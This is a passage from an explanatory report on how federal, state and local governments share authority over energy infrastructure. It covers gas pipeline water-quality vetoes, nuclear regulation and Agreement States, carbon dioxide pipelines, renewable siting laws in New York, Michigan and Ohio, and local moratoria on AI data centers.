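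Williams had already held a groundbreaking in April. In November it told investors that the ruling could threaten its plan to have the pipeline running by the following winter, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Williams 3Q* (2026). Review therefore came in time to matter, unlike in the Atlantic Sunrise case, and it protected people affected by the project from their own state's decision as well as from FERC's. Section 401 gives opponents a second agency whose reasoning they can challenge.

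### PennEast and the taking of state land

New Jersey had earlier tried to stop a different pipeline by refusing to give up its land. PennEast, which held a FERC certificate for a line from Pennsylvania into New Jersey, sued to take rights of way across private and public property. The state held interests in 42 of the parcels, mostly easements that protected farmland or open space. New Jersey argued that a private company could not sue it in federal court without the state's consent.

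The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for the pipeline company in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (June 2021). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the states had accepted federal eminent domain when they joined the Union, and that Congress could pass that power on to a private certificate holder. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that Congress was using its commerce power, which does not allow it to strip states of their immunity from private lawsuits.

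PennEast canceled its pipeline about three months after New Jersey lost the constitutional case over state-owned land. The company said it still lacked several permits, including the state's water quality certification under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. After the ruling, states can no longer rely on owning land along the route to stop a pipeline, so section 401 is more valuable to them.

### Local protection or regional energy policy?

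Supporters of the veto point to damage that earlier pipelines did. Roger Downs of the Sierra Club told Oil & Gas Watch that the company behind the Iroquois pipeline pleaded guilty in 1996 to hundreds of Clean Water Act violations while building across New York, mostly for letting soil wash into streams. New York says the Constitution pipeline would cross 251 bodies of water and harm 85 acres of wetlands and nearby land. A state agency that knows those streams and will have to deal with them afterward has a good claim to set conditions. When New York finally approved NESE, it attached 57 project-specific conditions.

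The state's review also helped correct a federal record. FERC's 2019 environmental statement relied on a clam count from Transco that was nearly 19 times too high, and the mistake was discovered only when the company went back to New York. The error had made the project look worse, so a careful state review can help a developer too.

Critics see the water review as a pretext. *New York Again Tries To Block Constitution Pipeline* (2026), an article by the law firm Flaster Greenberg, argues that certification was largely an administrative task until Governor Andrew Cuomo changed it in 2016, and that New York has been usurping FERC's power ever since. The strongest support for this view comes from Oil & Gas Watch, which covers the industry critically and reports that Cuomo told his environmental department to deny certification to every fossil fuel pipeline. If so, even a complete application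 could not have succeeded. The 2017 ruling does not disprove this, because the judges asked only whether the state's stated reason held up.

It is less clear that New York has been deciding energy policy for its neighbors. Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), says the Constitution pipeline would steady New England's power grid and lower prices there. But the line would end in New York and feed pipelines that opponents say are already at or near capacity. Catskill Mountainkeeper, one of the groups suing FERC, adds in *After BAAJA, NY Electeds Must Stop Trump's Constitution Pipeline Giveaway* (2026) that no utility has signed up for the gas. If the group is right, it is hard to show that New York's refusal has done much harm to people elsewhere.

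NESE is a better test, and in that case New Jersey faces the difficult choice. Dredging would stir up contaminated sediment in New Jersey's part of the bay to supply gas to homes in New York. Pennsylvania faced a similar problem with the Transource power line. New York's earlier refusals, by contrast, mainly affected New York customers, who could hold their own governor responsible.

The veto protects water fairly well, but it also lets a governor who opposes gas block pipelines for other reasons. The law does little to separate these motives, because a state agency has to express any objection in terms of water quality. Judges can reject a denial that lacks evidence, but such a governor with a competent staff can usually find a stream that a pipeline would damage.

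The veto can also come too late to protect everyone on a route. Gillian Giannetti of the NRDC said Constitution's developers cut down trees in Pennsylvania and destroyed a maple farm before they had all their permits. New York's denial later stopped the pipeline.

### Washington's attempts to narrow the veto

Since 2025 the federal government has tried in several ways to limit what states can block. The EPA proposed a rule that would let states consider only pollution that enters a waterway from a specific source, such as a pipe, and not the effects of the whole project. Under that rule, New York could probably still have raised contaminated sediment in its NESE review, but probably not its concern that a shallow pipe would interfere with fishing gear and future cables. In January 2026 a hundred organizations urged the agency to drop the proposal, partly because it would also limit state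 reviews of data centers and dams.

On December 1, 2026, the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) and sent it to Trump (Treisman 2026, *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*). The bill is meant to speed up both clean energy and fossil fuel projects. It won over labor unions and the clean energy industry but not environmental and tribal groups, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill*.

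BAAJA's changes to section 401 are among the most disputed parts of the bill. *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026), an essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, accuses the bill of needlessly taking "an ax" to the section. Clean Water Action's *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble* (2026) describes the changes as concessions the oil and gas industry has wanted for years, made in exchange for uncertain gains for clean energy. The group also argues that the changes would do little about the delays that supporters cite to justify the bill. NESE lends that argument some support because New York decided on the 2025 application in about five months, well within the existing limit.

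In October, the Energy Department also offered Williams up to $42 million for permitting and other work needed before construction of the Constitution pipeline could start (Oil & Gas Watch, *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding*, 2026). The department is therefore helping to pay for an application that another federal agency has to judge.

During the NBA finals, Trump threatened to block offshore wind projects in New York unless Hochul sped up the Constitution pipeline, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Regulators Must Halt Review of Constitution Natural Gas Pipeline*. The advocacy group asked FERC to stop its review because of the threat. Hochul had approved NESE but continued to oppose Constitution.

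Such bargaining is worse for accountability than a change in the law. A vote in Congress to narrow section 401 is public, and the new rule applies to every state. When a president trades one project for another, residents near the pipeline get no hearing on the trade, and the record a court reviews may not mention it.

A veto over one subject gives a state real influence over a federal decision if the state acts on time and can defend its reasons. The veto is weaker when the state needs other approvals from the federal government.

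## Can safety and siting be given to different levels of government?

New York had to base its objections to gas pipelines on water quality, whereas a state that opposes a nuclear power plant can use almost any argument except radiation safety. Federal law reserves radiation safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and lets each state decide whether it needs a plant and whether its customers can afford one. Authority over carbon dioxide pipelines is divided similarly, with the federal government regulating safety and states controlling routes.

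The same fact can matter to both levels of government. If there is nowhere to dispose of a reactor's waste, that is both a safety problem and a cost problem, and judges have had to decide which of the two a state was really worried about.

### Which reasons a state may give

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but gave the states no role in regulating it. In 1959 Congress added section 274, which deals mostly with radioactive materials in hospitals, laboratories and factories. But one subsection, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, preserves states' power to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

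Minnesota soon tested the limits of that phrase. Its pollution agency gave Northern States Power a permit for a reactor at Monticello on condition that the plant release far less radioactivity than federal rules allowed. The company sued, and in *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1971) the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the condition down. The judges reasoned that Congress had no reason to protect state rules made for other purposes unless it meant to exclude state rules about radiation. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1972 without an opinion. States therefore cannot set stricter radiation limits for reactors than the federal government does.

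California tried a different approach in 1976. One new law required the state's energy commission to check that each proposed nuclear plant would have "adequate capacity" to store its spent fuel. Another halted new plants until the commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court found it too early to rule on the storage law but unanimously upheld the moratorium.

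Justice Byron White agreed with the utilities that the federal government occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, so a moratorium based on safety would have failed. But California had given an economic reason, that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might run out of storage and shut down, leaving customers to pay for it. White accepted this and declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. He also thought the search pointless, since a state could stop nuclear plants anyway by finding them uneconomic. Justice Harry Blackmun would have let a state ban new plants even out of fear of accidents, because he thought refusing to have a plant was different from regulating how one is built.

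Anderson (1983), in *The Role of the States in Energy Regulation*, noted that only a few years earlier federal energy proposals had included little or no role for states. After the ruling, a state could block nuclear plants entirely but could not require them to be safer. California has approved no new nuclear plant since it passed the law.

States also kept their power to make companies pay for harm. In November 1974, plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, who worked at a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma. She died in a car crash days later. Her father sued, and a jury awarded her estate about $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that punitive damages are meant to change a company's conduct and so regulate safety just as a state rule would.

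In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for Silkwood's estate. Justice White acknowledged a tension between the ruling and the federal government's exclusive power over safety, but found that when Congress set up an insurance scheme for nuclear accidents, it had assumed state injury law would still apply. Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that a jury could now punish a company for conduct that federal inspectors had accepted. He had a point, because a jury could make Kerr-McGee pay millions for not taking a precaution that no Oklahoma agency could have required. The argument for White's result is that federal inspectors do not compensate anyone, so without state law an injured worker might have had no remedy.

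*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* raised the question of motive again. A company wanted to mine the largest uranium deposit in the United States, in southern Virginia, but the state had banned uranium mining since the 1980s. The NRC does not regulate mining on private land, but it does regulate milling the ore and the radioactive waste that milling leaves behind. The company argued that Virginia was really worried about the milling and the waste, and was using its power over mining to control activities it had no authority to regulate.

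The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's uranium mining ban by 6 to 3 in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but the six justices in the majority disagreed on the reasoning, as Roll Call's *Virginia wins uranium mining ban battle in Supreme Court* (2019) reported. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others thought judges should not examine legislators' motives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others upheld the ban without settling that question. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two others, thought a state may not use its control of mining to regulate the radiation hazards of later steps in uranium production. The law professor Emily Hammond concluded that the case left the role of legislative purpose unclear (Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted*).

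A careful legislature can cope with this uncertainty by citing costs, land or jobs in its record and leaving out radiation. That makes the law predictable for states with good lawyers, but it is bad for accountability because the reasons residents read may not be the ones that motivated their representatives.

### How a state takes over part of radiation safety

Section 274 also lets a state become an Agreement State and regulate some radioactive materials itself. Kentucky was the first, in 1962 (NRC, *Agreement State Program*), and Indiana became the forty-first on September 30, 2026 (gHale, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*, 2026).

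A state can take over regulating three kinds of material: isotopes such as those hospitals use for diagnosis and treatment, uranium and thorium, and amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction. The NRC still regulates reactors, enrichment plants, imports and exports, and anything that involves national defense. When Connecticut joined in 2025, the NRC transferred 104 licenses to the state but kept regulating the two reactors at Millstone (Nuclear News' *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (2025)).

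In March 2026, before Indiana joined, the states oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 materials licenses, or 89 percent, according to the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026).

The legal mechanism is unusual because the NRC discontinues its own authority over the materials instead of delegating it, and the state regulates them under state law. The commission's policy statement in the Federal Register (2017) explains the two tests a state must pass to qualify.

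The first is adequacy. The program must protect public health and safety about as well as the NRC's own, which means having the legal authority to license, inspect and punish, enough qualified staff, and a way of responding to accidents and complaints. The second is compatibility, which concerns everyone outside the state. The program must not create conflicts, gaps or duplication in the national system. The NRC sorts its own rules by how closely a state has to follow them:

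| Category | Subject of the rule | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic standards, such as radiation dose limits | Adopt an essentially identical rule |
| B | Matters that cross state lines, such as transport | Adopt an essentially identical rule |
| C | Other matters where a gap or conflict would disturb the national system | Achieve the same objective; may be stricter |
| D | Everything else that is open to states | Nothing |
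| NRC | Reactors, exports and other reserved matters | Stay out |

Categories A and B set both a floor and a ceiling for state rules, while category C sets only a floor. Even under category C, a state may not be so strict that it prohibits a practice federal law allows in the national interest, unless it has a sound reason based on radiation or the environment. Under this scheme, whether federal law preempts the states depends on the particular rule.

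Indiana's application illustrates the procedure. The governor sent a letter of intent in June 2021 and a formal request in January 2026. NRC staff judged the program against 28 criteria (NRC, *State of Indiana*, 2026), and the commission published the proposed agreement for comment once a week for four weeks, as section 274 requires. The staff found several small mismatches between Indiana's rules and the federal ones, and accepted the state's promise to fix them. Governor Mike Braun and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, signed the agreement on September 24 (Cassel, *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement*, 2026). Indiana became responsible for 213 licenses, with the equivalent of four full-time professional and technical staff.

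The approval took eight months, after more than four years of preparation. Braun said the agreement could lead to more reliable and affordable power, but it is hard to see how, since the agreement covers no power plants and NRC records show that Indiana has no operating reactor.

### How the federal government checks the states and takes power back

Teams of experts from the NRC and other Agreement States review each program every few years. A board of senior NRC managers then rates it, with a state representative taking part. The NRC first schedules more frequent calls with a weak program, then places it under heightened oversight, which requires the program to write an improvement plan. The next steps are probation, suspension and termination, each of which needs a vote of the commissioners. In an emergency, the NRC can suspend an agreement immediately, without a hearing, if the state has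 failed to deal with the danger. It may then use its powers only as far as needed to contain the danger.

The commission has been slow to use the heavier sanctions. It first put a state on probation in August 2013, when it sanctioned Georgia, and lifted the probation a year later (NRC (2014)). Mississippi was the second state on probation, from September 2022 until late 2023 (NRC (2023)). States can also give power back. In 2023 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, asked the NRC to resume evaluating the safety of devices that contain sealed radioactive sources, after reviewers faulted the state's work.

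The results are mostly good. In fiscal year 2024, 36 of 40 programs (39 states and the NRC's own) were adequate without qualification, according to the NRC's *Annual Report on the National Materials Program Performance for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The other four, in Arkansas, Mississippi, New York and Washington, were adequate but needed improvement. Florida, New York and North Carolina failed the compatibility test. States have three years to adopt a new NRC rule, and the most common weakness is missing that deadline. These ratings call for some caution because the NRC is grading a system it helps run, though it did report that Washington State's poor results caused it to miss a target set by Congress.

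Washington State had lost many of its trained staff and could not keep up with inspections. The problem is wider than one state. Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the Organization of Agreement States, told the commissioners that the main problems were a lack of staff, training, experts and resources, according to an NRC transcript. Section 274 lets the NRC train state employees but does not allow federal money for running state programs.

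Two recent changes could strain the states further. The NRC is rewriting its regulations under a presidential order, and every Agreement State will have to update its own to match. The commission has also extended the time between reviews to as long as six years for the strongest programs, although those on heightened oversight keep their existing schedule (NRC's *Performance-Based Extension to Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program Review Cycles* (2026)). Fewer reviews will save work for everyone, but the NRC may take longer to learn that a state has fallen behind.

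The program has worked for more than sixty years with material that suits it, since there are thousands of similar licenses, the users are local, and the rules are well understood. That record doesn't show that a state could supervise a reactor, because Congress has never let one try.

### Slow licensing and the 2025 deadlines

Reactor regulation stayed with one federal agency because reactors are complex and because of early accidents. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that a fatal accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966 added to pressure for an independent regulator. The old Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress gave its regulatory role to the NRC in the 1970s.

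The NRC has a reputation for slowness. In Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. Caps on the hourly fees that applicants pay are supposed to enforce the deadlines. He also ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to reconsider the model it uses to estimate harm from low doses of radiation.

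The two reactors are units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and their history suggests that licensing was not the main problem. They began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Licensing took about four years, from the company's application in 2008 to early 2012, and construction took more than eleven. The regulator may still be responsible for part of the construction time, since builders have to meet the agency's requirements and document that they have. According to an NRC performance report, the agency completed no new-reactor licensing action of the kind Congress tracks in five quarters between spring 2024 and early 2026, but that may reflect how few companies had applied as much as how fast the agency works.

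Some changes are already in force, such as new rules on which decisions can skip an environmental review (NRC's *Categorical Exclusions From Environmental Review* (2026)). With reactors, as with pipelines, an agency facing a deadline may run short of time and refuse an application or approve it without enough study. Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, which made it harder to regard the commission as independent.

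The *Northern States* ruling makes this more serious because a state that thinks the new federal standards are too lax cannot write stricter ones for reactors. It can only refuse the plant and give an economic reason.

The states' half of the division has also failed. South Carolina passed a law in 2007 that let a utility charge customers for new reactors while it was building them. The NRC licensed two at the V.C. Summer plant, and the state's regulators approved a series of rate increases to pay for them. The owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. No one had shown the design to be unsafe, but the state had done a poor job of judging whether the project was affordable, which was its responsibility.

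### Yucca Mountain: a lawful override and no repository

The federal government won its clearest legal victory over a state on nuclear waste. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Energy Department to find a place to bury spent reactor fuel. If the president chose a site, the host state could formally object, and the objection would stand unless both houses of Congress voted to override it.

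The department had narrowed its search to sites in Texas, Washington and Nevada when Congress intervened in 1987 and told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada had no nuclear power plant, and many of its residents concluded that their state had lost because it was politically weak. President George W. Bush approved the site in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn objected in April. The House voted 306 to 117 to override his objection, the Senate agreed in July, and Bush signed the resolution.

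The override was lawful. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected Nevada's argument that Congress had no power to single out the state. But the court faulted the site's radiation standard, which covered only the first 10,000 years, and sent it back to the Environmental Protection Agency.

The Energy Department applied to the NRC for a license in 2008. By then Nevada had refused to grant the water the project needed, and Nevada's Harry Reid had become Senate majority leader. The state filed more than 200 objections in the licensing case. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and the NRC stopped its review the next year. In 2013 a court ordered the agency to continue with the money it had left. Its staff finished their safety evaluation in early 2015 and found that the design met nearly all the requirements, with the main exceptions being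 the land and water rights the department lacked. Congress has not paid for the rest of the licensing process, and the country still has no repository for spent fuel.

The waste remains at reactor sites in more than thirty states. The federal government promised utilities that it would start collecting the waste in 1998, and it has paid them more than $10 billion in damages for failing to do so.

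Waiting might not work for every state, because Nevada was lucky in its senator and presidential candidates want to please the state. But the override removed only one of Nevada's powers. The state kept its water law, its right to take part in the NRC's hearings and its votes in Congress, and a project that takes decades gives an unwilling state many chances to use them.

Sites with more local consent have done better. A repository for defense waste opened in New Mexico in 1999 after long disputes, with the state holding its own permit authority over the hazardous chemicals in the waste. Finnish law gives the host municipality an absolute veto, and the council of Eurajoki, which already had reactors, voted in 2000 to accept the national repository. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the New Mexico site takes no spent fuel and Eurajoki's residents knew the industry and had jobs in it.

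### *NRC v. Texas* and the price of only commenting

Without a repository, private companies proposed to store spent fuel temporarily. In 2021 the NRC licensed one of them, Interim Storage Partners, to keep fuel in Andrews County in western Texas, just after the state had passed a law against such storage. Texas and a local landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, challenged the license in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The court threw out the license in 2023, holding that Congress had never authorized the NRC to license private storage away from a reactor.

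On June 18, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6 to 3 without deciding what the NRC could license. Federal law lets only a "party" to the licensing case ask an appeals court to review the license. Texas had commented on the environmental review but had not applied to become a party. Fasken had applied, but the NRC had turned it down. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that neither could sue over the license itself. Fasken could challenge only the NRC's refusal to admit it, and it had already done that in another court and lost. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two others, thought both had done enough to count as parties.

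The rule was strict but not unfair to Texas. Section 274 entitles states to notice of applications that the NRC still decides, and lets them offer evidence and question witnesses without taking a side. Texas could have used the hearing process but did not. Fasken's position is more troubling, because the agency whose decision it wanted to challenge also decided whether it could be a party. FERC's tolling orders also gave the agency influence over who reached a court and when.

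The ruling also revived a similar license the NRC had given Holtec in New Mexico, but Holtec gave up the project a few months later. New Mexico had passed its own law against storage without state consent, and the company did not think the state would change its position. As in Nevada, the federal government won the legal argument but did not get a site for the fuel.

### Carbon dioxide pipelines

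Federal safety regulation and state siting authority are harder to separate for carbon dioxide pipelines, because one county ordinance can concern both. The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration sets the pipelines' safety standards. Congress has barred states from adding their own standards for interstate pipelines, but it has denied the agency any power over where a pipeline goes. While FERC approves routes for gas pipelines, no federal body does so for carbon dioxide pipelines, and no federal certificate lets the company take land.

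Summit Carbon Solutions planned about 2,500 miles of pipe through Iowa, Nebraska, Minnesota and the Dakotas to collect carbon dioxide from ethanol plants and bury it in North Dakota. People on the route had reason to worry, because in February 2020 a carbon dioxide pipeline broke near Satartia, Mississippi, after heavy rain moved the ground around it. The gas is heavier than air and can suffocate people, and about 45 people went to the hospital. The federal pipeline safety agency promised better standards, proposed them in January 2025, and withdrew the proposal within days when the administration changed.

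Two Iowa counties, Shelby and Story, passed ordinances requiring the pipeline to keep a minimum distance from houses and other places where people gather. Summit and an Iowa farmer, William Couser, sued. A district judge blocked the ordinances in December 2023, and the Eighth Circuit agreed in *Couser v. Shelby County*. It treated the distances as safety standards because county officials had adopted them largely out of fear of a rupture, so federal law displaced them. The ordinances also conflicted with state law, under which the Iowa utilities commission decides the route.

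The purpose of the local rules mattered here, as it had in *PG&E*. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit had let a Texas city enforce a minimum distance between a gas compressor station and its neighbors because the city's main aim was to protect the neighborhood's character. Iowa's counties might have done better if they had cited property values and noise. Residents were most afraid of a rupture, but their county could not act on that concern.

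South Dakota stopped the same pipeline on grounds other than safety. Its utilities commission refused a permit in 2023, partly because the route violated county setback rules that the commission chose not to override. In August 2024 the state's supreme court held that Summit had not shown it was a common carrier, a company that transports goods for the public, which it had to be to take land by eminent domain. The legislature then banned eminent domain for carbon dioxide pipelines, and Governor Larry Rhoden signed the ban in March 2025. The commission rejected Summit's second application the next month because the company no longer had a route it could expect to build.

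South Dakota's ban sets no safety standard, so the federal pipeline law does not displace it. Iowa had approved its part of the project in June 2024 on condition that Summit get its approvals in the Dakotas before it started building, so South Dakota's decision held up ethanol plants in Iowa, much as Missouri's refusals held up the Grain Belt Express. The ban gave South Dakota's landowners a real power to say no, which few people on a gas pipeline route ever get. Supporters of the project would answer that a handful of owners can now defeat something most of their neighbors have agreed to.

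Safety and siting can be given to different levels of government. The Agreement States show that even safety can be shared if someone defines which rules must match and checks that they do. But when the higher level takes over safety decisions and people do not trust them, they will use whatever power they still have and give reasons other than safety.

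## Who decides where power plants and AI data centers go?

Most power plants, like carbon dioxide pipelines, need no federal approval for their location. The main exceptions are nuclear reactors and hydroelectric dams. Congress left decisions about other plants to the states in 1935, and many states passed some or all of those decisions on to counties and towns. A rural county board can therefore have more say over a wind farm than FERC does. Data centers come under the same local land-use law because zoning boards treat them as very large buildings that need a lot of power and often a lot of water.

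### Why Congress left power plants alone

Stein (2012), in *The Tipping Point of Federalism*, calls this arrangement "curious". Railroads, gas pipelines, wireless networks and power lines all started under state or local control, and Congress eventually gave the federal government a larger role in each. The usual reasons for a larger federal role also apply to power plants. Their pollution crosses state lines, neighbors may block plants that a whole region needs, and a state with lax rules can attract the dirtiest ones. Stein argues that Congress felt less pressure to act on power plants because federal agencies found other ways to influence what companies built, such as pollution limits and leases on federal land.

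The contrast has become less striking since 2012. One of Stein's four examples is the 2005 law on power lines, which FERC has still never used to permit a line. Power lines and power plants also differ in practice, because one state's refusal can stop a long line, but a developer that cannot build a plant in Missouri can often build it in Kansas instead.

Wind and solar farms can be built in fewer places, since they need wind or sun and a great deal of open land. Lyons (2014), in *Federalism and the Rise of Renewable Energy*, accepts that this makes siting a regional problem but opposes federal control, because state and local officials know their land and can try different approaches. Lyons reports that American wind capacity grew from about 2,500 megawatts at the end of 1999 to about 60,000 at the end of 2012. Local control evidently did not prevent this growth, although developers probably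 used the best and emptiest sites first.

A 1996 federal law on wireless towers is a compromise between local and federal control. Local governments still decide where towers go, but they may not ban wireless service altogether or refuse a tower out of fear of radio emissions that meet federal limits. Some states have since set similar limits on their own towns' control over wind and solar farms.

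### How New York and Michigan overrode their towns

New York has rewritten its siting law repeatedly. An earlier law for large power plants expired at the end of 2002, which left wind developers to negotiate with town boards. In 2011 the legislature gave a state board of five state officials and two local residents the power to approve plants of 25 megawatts or more. The board could set aside a local rule it found unreasonably burdensome, and it had a year to decide once an application was complete. But developers had to complete long preliminary stages first, and the board approved its first wind farm in January 2018.

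In April 2020 the legislature moved large wind and solar projects to a new Office of Renewable Energy Siting, which had no local members. The process it set up works like this:

1. The developer meets local officials at least 60 days before applying and identifies any local rules it wants the state to waive.
2. The office has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete.
3. Within another 60 days it publishes a draft permit, based largely on standard conditions for all projects, and the town can state whether the project complies with local law.
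4. If the town or residents raise a substantial issue, an administrative law judge holds a hearing.
5. The office decides within a year of the complete application, or within six months for some previously developed sites. If it misses the deadline, the developer gets the permit automatically.

The office can waive a local rule that it finds unreasonably burdensome in view of the state's climate targets. The town must still be consulted and can use money from the developer to hire its own experts, but it can't refuse the project. In 2024 the legislature added major power lines to the office's work.

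Under Michigan's Public Act 233 of 2023, a township or county can decide on a project first if it adopts an ordinance no stricter than the state's standards on matters such as noise and distance from homes. It then has 120 days to rule on an application, and the developer can agree to extend this by up to 120 more. If it has no such ordinance, misses the deadline or refuses a project that meets the standards, the developer can apply to the Michigan Public Service Commission, which must decide within a year of receiving a complete application. A developer that gets its permit from the commission pays the host community $2,000 per megawatt and contributes up to $75,000 toward each affected community's cost of taking part in the case.

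Michigan's law is a backstop, like FERC's power over transmission lines, but it is better designed. The developer knows in advance what standards the local government must apply, and an agency is ready to take the case. A township can't keep control of a project by quickly rejecting it, as a state could after the *Piedmont* ruling.

### Ohio's county veto

In 2021, Ohio instead gave counties more power. The state's Power Siting Board had decided on large power plants for decades. Senate Bill 52 let county commissioners close all or part of the unincorporated land in their county to large wind and solar farms, although residents can petition for a referendum on the closure. Even where land remains open, a developer must hold a public meeting at least 90 days before it applies to the state, and the commissioners then have 90 days to bar the project or shrink it. If a project reaches the state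 board, two local officials join the board as voting members to consider it.

Senate Bill 52 gave counties no equivalent veto over gas or coal plants. That is hard to explain if the aim was to protect farmland and views, since people live near gas plants too. The best argument for the distinction is that a gas plant takes up far less land than a solar farm with the same output.

| | New York (2020) | Michigan (2023) | Ohio (2021) |
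|---|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Wind and solar of 25 megawatts or more | Solar and storage of 50 megawatts or more, wind of 100 or more | Solar of 50 megawatts or more, wind of 5 or more |
| Who decides | State office | Local government if its rules fit the state's; otherwise a state commission | State board, unless the county objects |
| Main deadline | One year from a complete application | 120 days locally; one year at the commission | 90 days for the county to object |
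| What local government keeps | Consultation, a hearing, and money for experts | A first decision under state standards | A veto |

### What the siting laws have done so far

More local governments are restricting wind and solar power. Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, which favors renewable energy, counted at least 459 counties and municipalities in 44 states with severe restrictions at the end of 2024, up from 395 in 41 states a year earlier. These figures don't show how much energy the country lost, because a ban in a county with little wind may have stopped nothing, while a single refusal in a windy one could have stopped several wind farms.

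New York's state office approved projects faster than the board it replaced. The board approved its first wind farm more than six years after its law passed. The office approved its first projects in early 2022, less than two years after the legislature created it, and approved more than a dozen in its first three years of taking applications. Some of those projects had begun under the old board, so part of the work was already done. The one-year limit also somewhat understates how long an application takes, because the year starts only when the office's staff accept the application as complete, and they can send it back for more information.

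Several towns and bird conservation groups sued over the office's regulations in 2021, arguing among other things that the state had not properly studied their environmental effects. They lost in the trial court and again on appeal in 2023.

Michigan's law took effect only in November 2024, and a contested project can spend a year or more in the process, so there are few results to measure yet. Dozens of townships and counties have already gone to court to appeal the commission's instructions for carrying out the law, which they said left local governments with less power than the legislature intended. An earlier campaign to repeal the law by ballot failed to collect enough signatures.

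In Ohio, more than twenty of the 88 counties have closed some or all of their unincorporated land to large wind or solar farms. When residents of Crawford County forced a referendum on their commissioners' wind ban in 2022, voters kept it by a wide margin. The state board also became more deferential to local governments. In 2022 it refused two large solar farms, Birch and Kingwood, mainly because local governments in the area opposed them, even though both applications predated the new law.

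State override is faster than local veto, at least for developers seeking approval. The result on accountability is mixed. An Ohio farmer who wants to lease land for solar panels can lose the chance because neighbors object, while a New York town can take part in every stage and still get a project that almost nobody there wants. The farmer can vote against the local officials responsible, and the town's residents can vote against the state officials responsible, but those state officials answer to voters across the whole state.

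### Towns pause data centers

Opposition to data centers has spread quickly, and state governments have resisted it much less. Towns usually respond with a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving new projects, often while officials write zoning rules. Montgomery County, Maryland, for example, approved an 18-month pause for data centers that use at least 25 megawatts, according to S&P Global.

Counts of local restrictions on data centers vary with what they include. A report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found 54 local moratoria in late July 2026, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt moratoria or permanent bans, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods, which advises developers, put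 the number of governments with bans or restrictions above 100 in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

McGuireWoods also estimates that these restrictions have blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. The research group Data Center Watch published the same figure in 2025 for projects that met local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, before most of the moratoria existed. The figure is probably out of date, and it doesn't measure the effect of moratoria. It also combines blocked projects with delayed ones, which makes it hard to tell whether local opposition reduces the amount of computing that companies build.

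States have been more hesitant than towns. Lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills, but by mid-July only those in Maine and New York had reached a governor (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a pause until November 2027, although she agreed that one would be "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states.

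New York's legislature voted in June for a one-year halt on state permits for data centers with a peak demand above 20 megawatts, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature. Governor Hochul instead signed an executive order on July 14 that pauses state environmental permits for a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes new rules. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* notes that nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May. The state can now hold up a data center that a town wants, as well as approve a solar farm over a town's objections.

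Texas, which has had much lighter regulation, halted new data center connections to its grid until an audit was finished, according to McGuireWoods. Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that Texas voters in November elected as governor Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centers.

A state could override its towns on data centers, as Michigan did for solar farms. *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that this is unlikely because data centers are too unpopular, although state preemption of local zoning worked for housing. Michigan and New York also had state energy targets that they could not meet if every town refused energy projects. Few states have a similar need for data centers within their own borders, though they might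 like the tax revenue.

### The November 2026 votes

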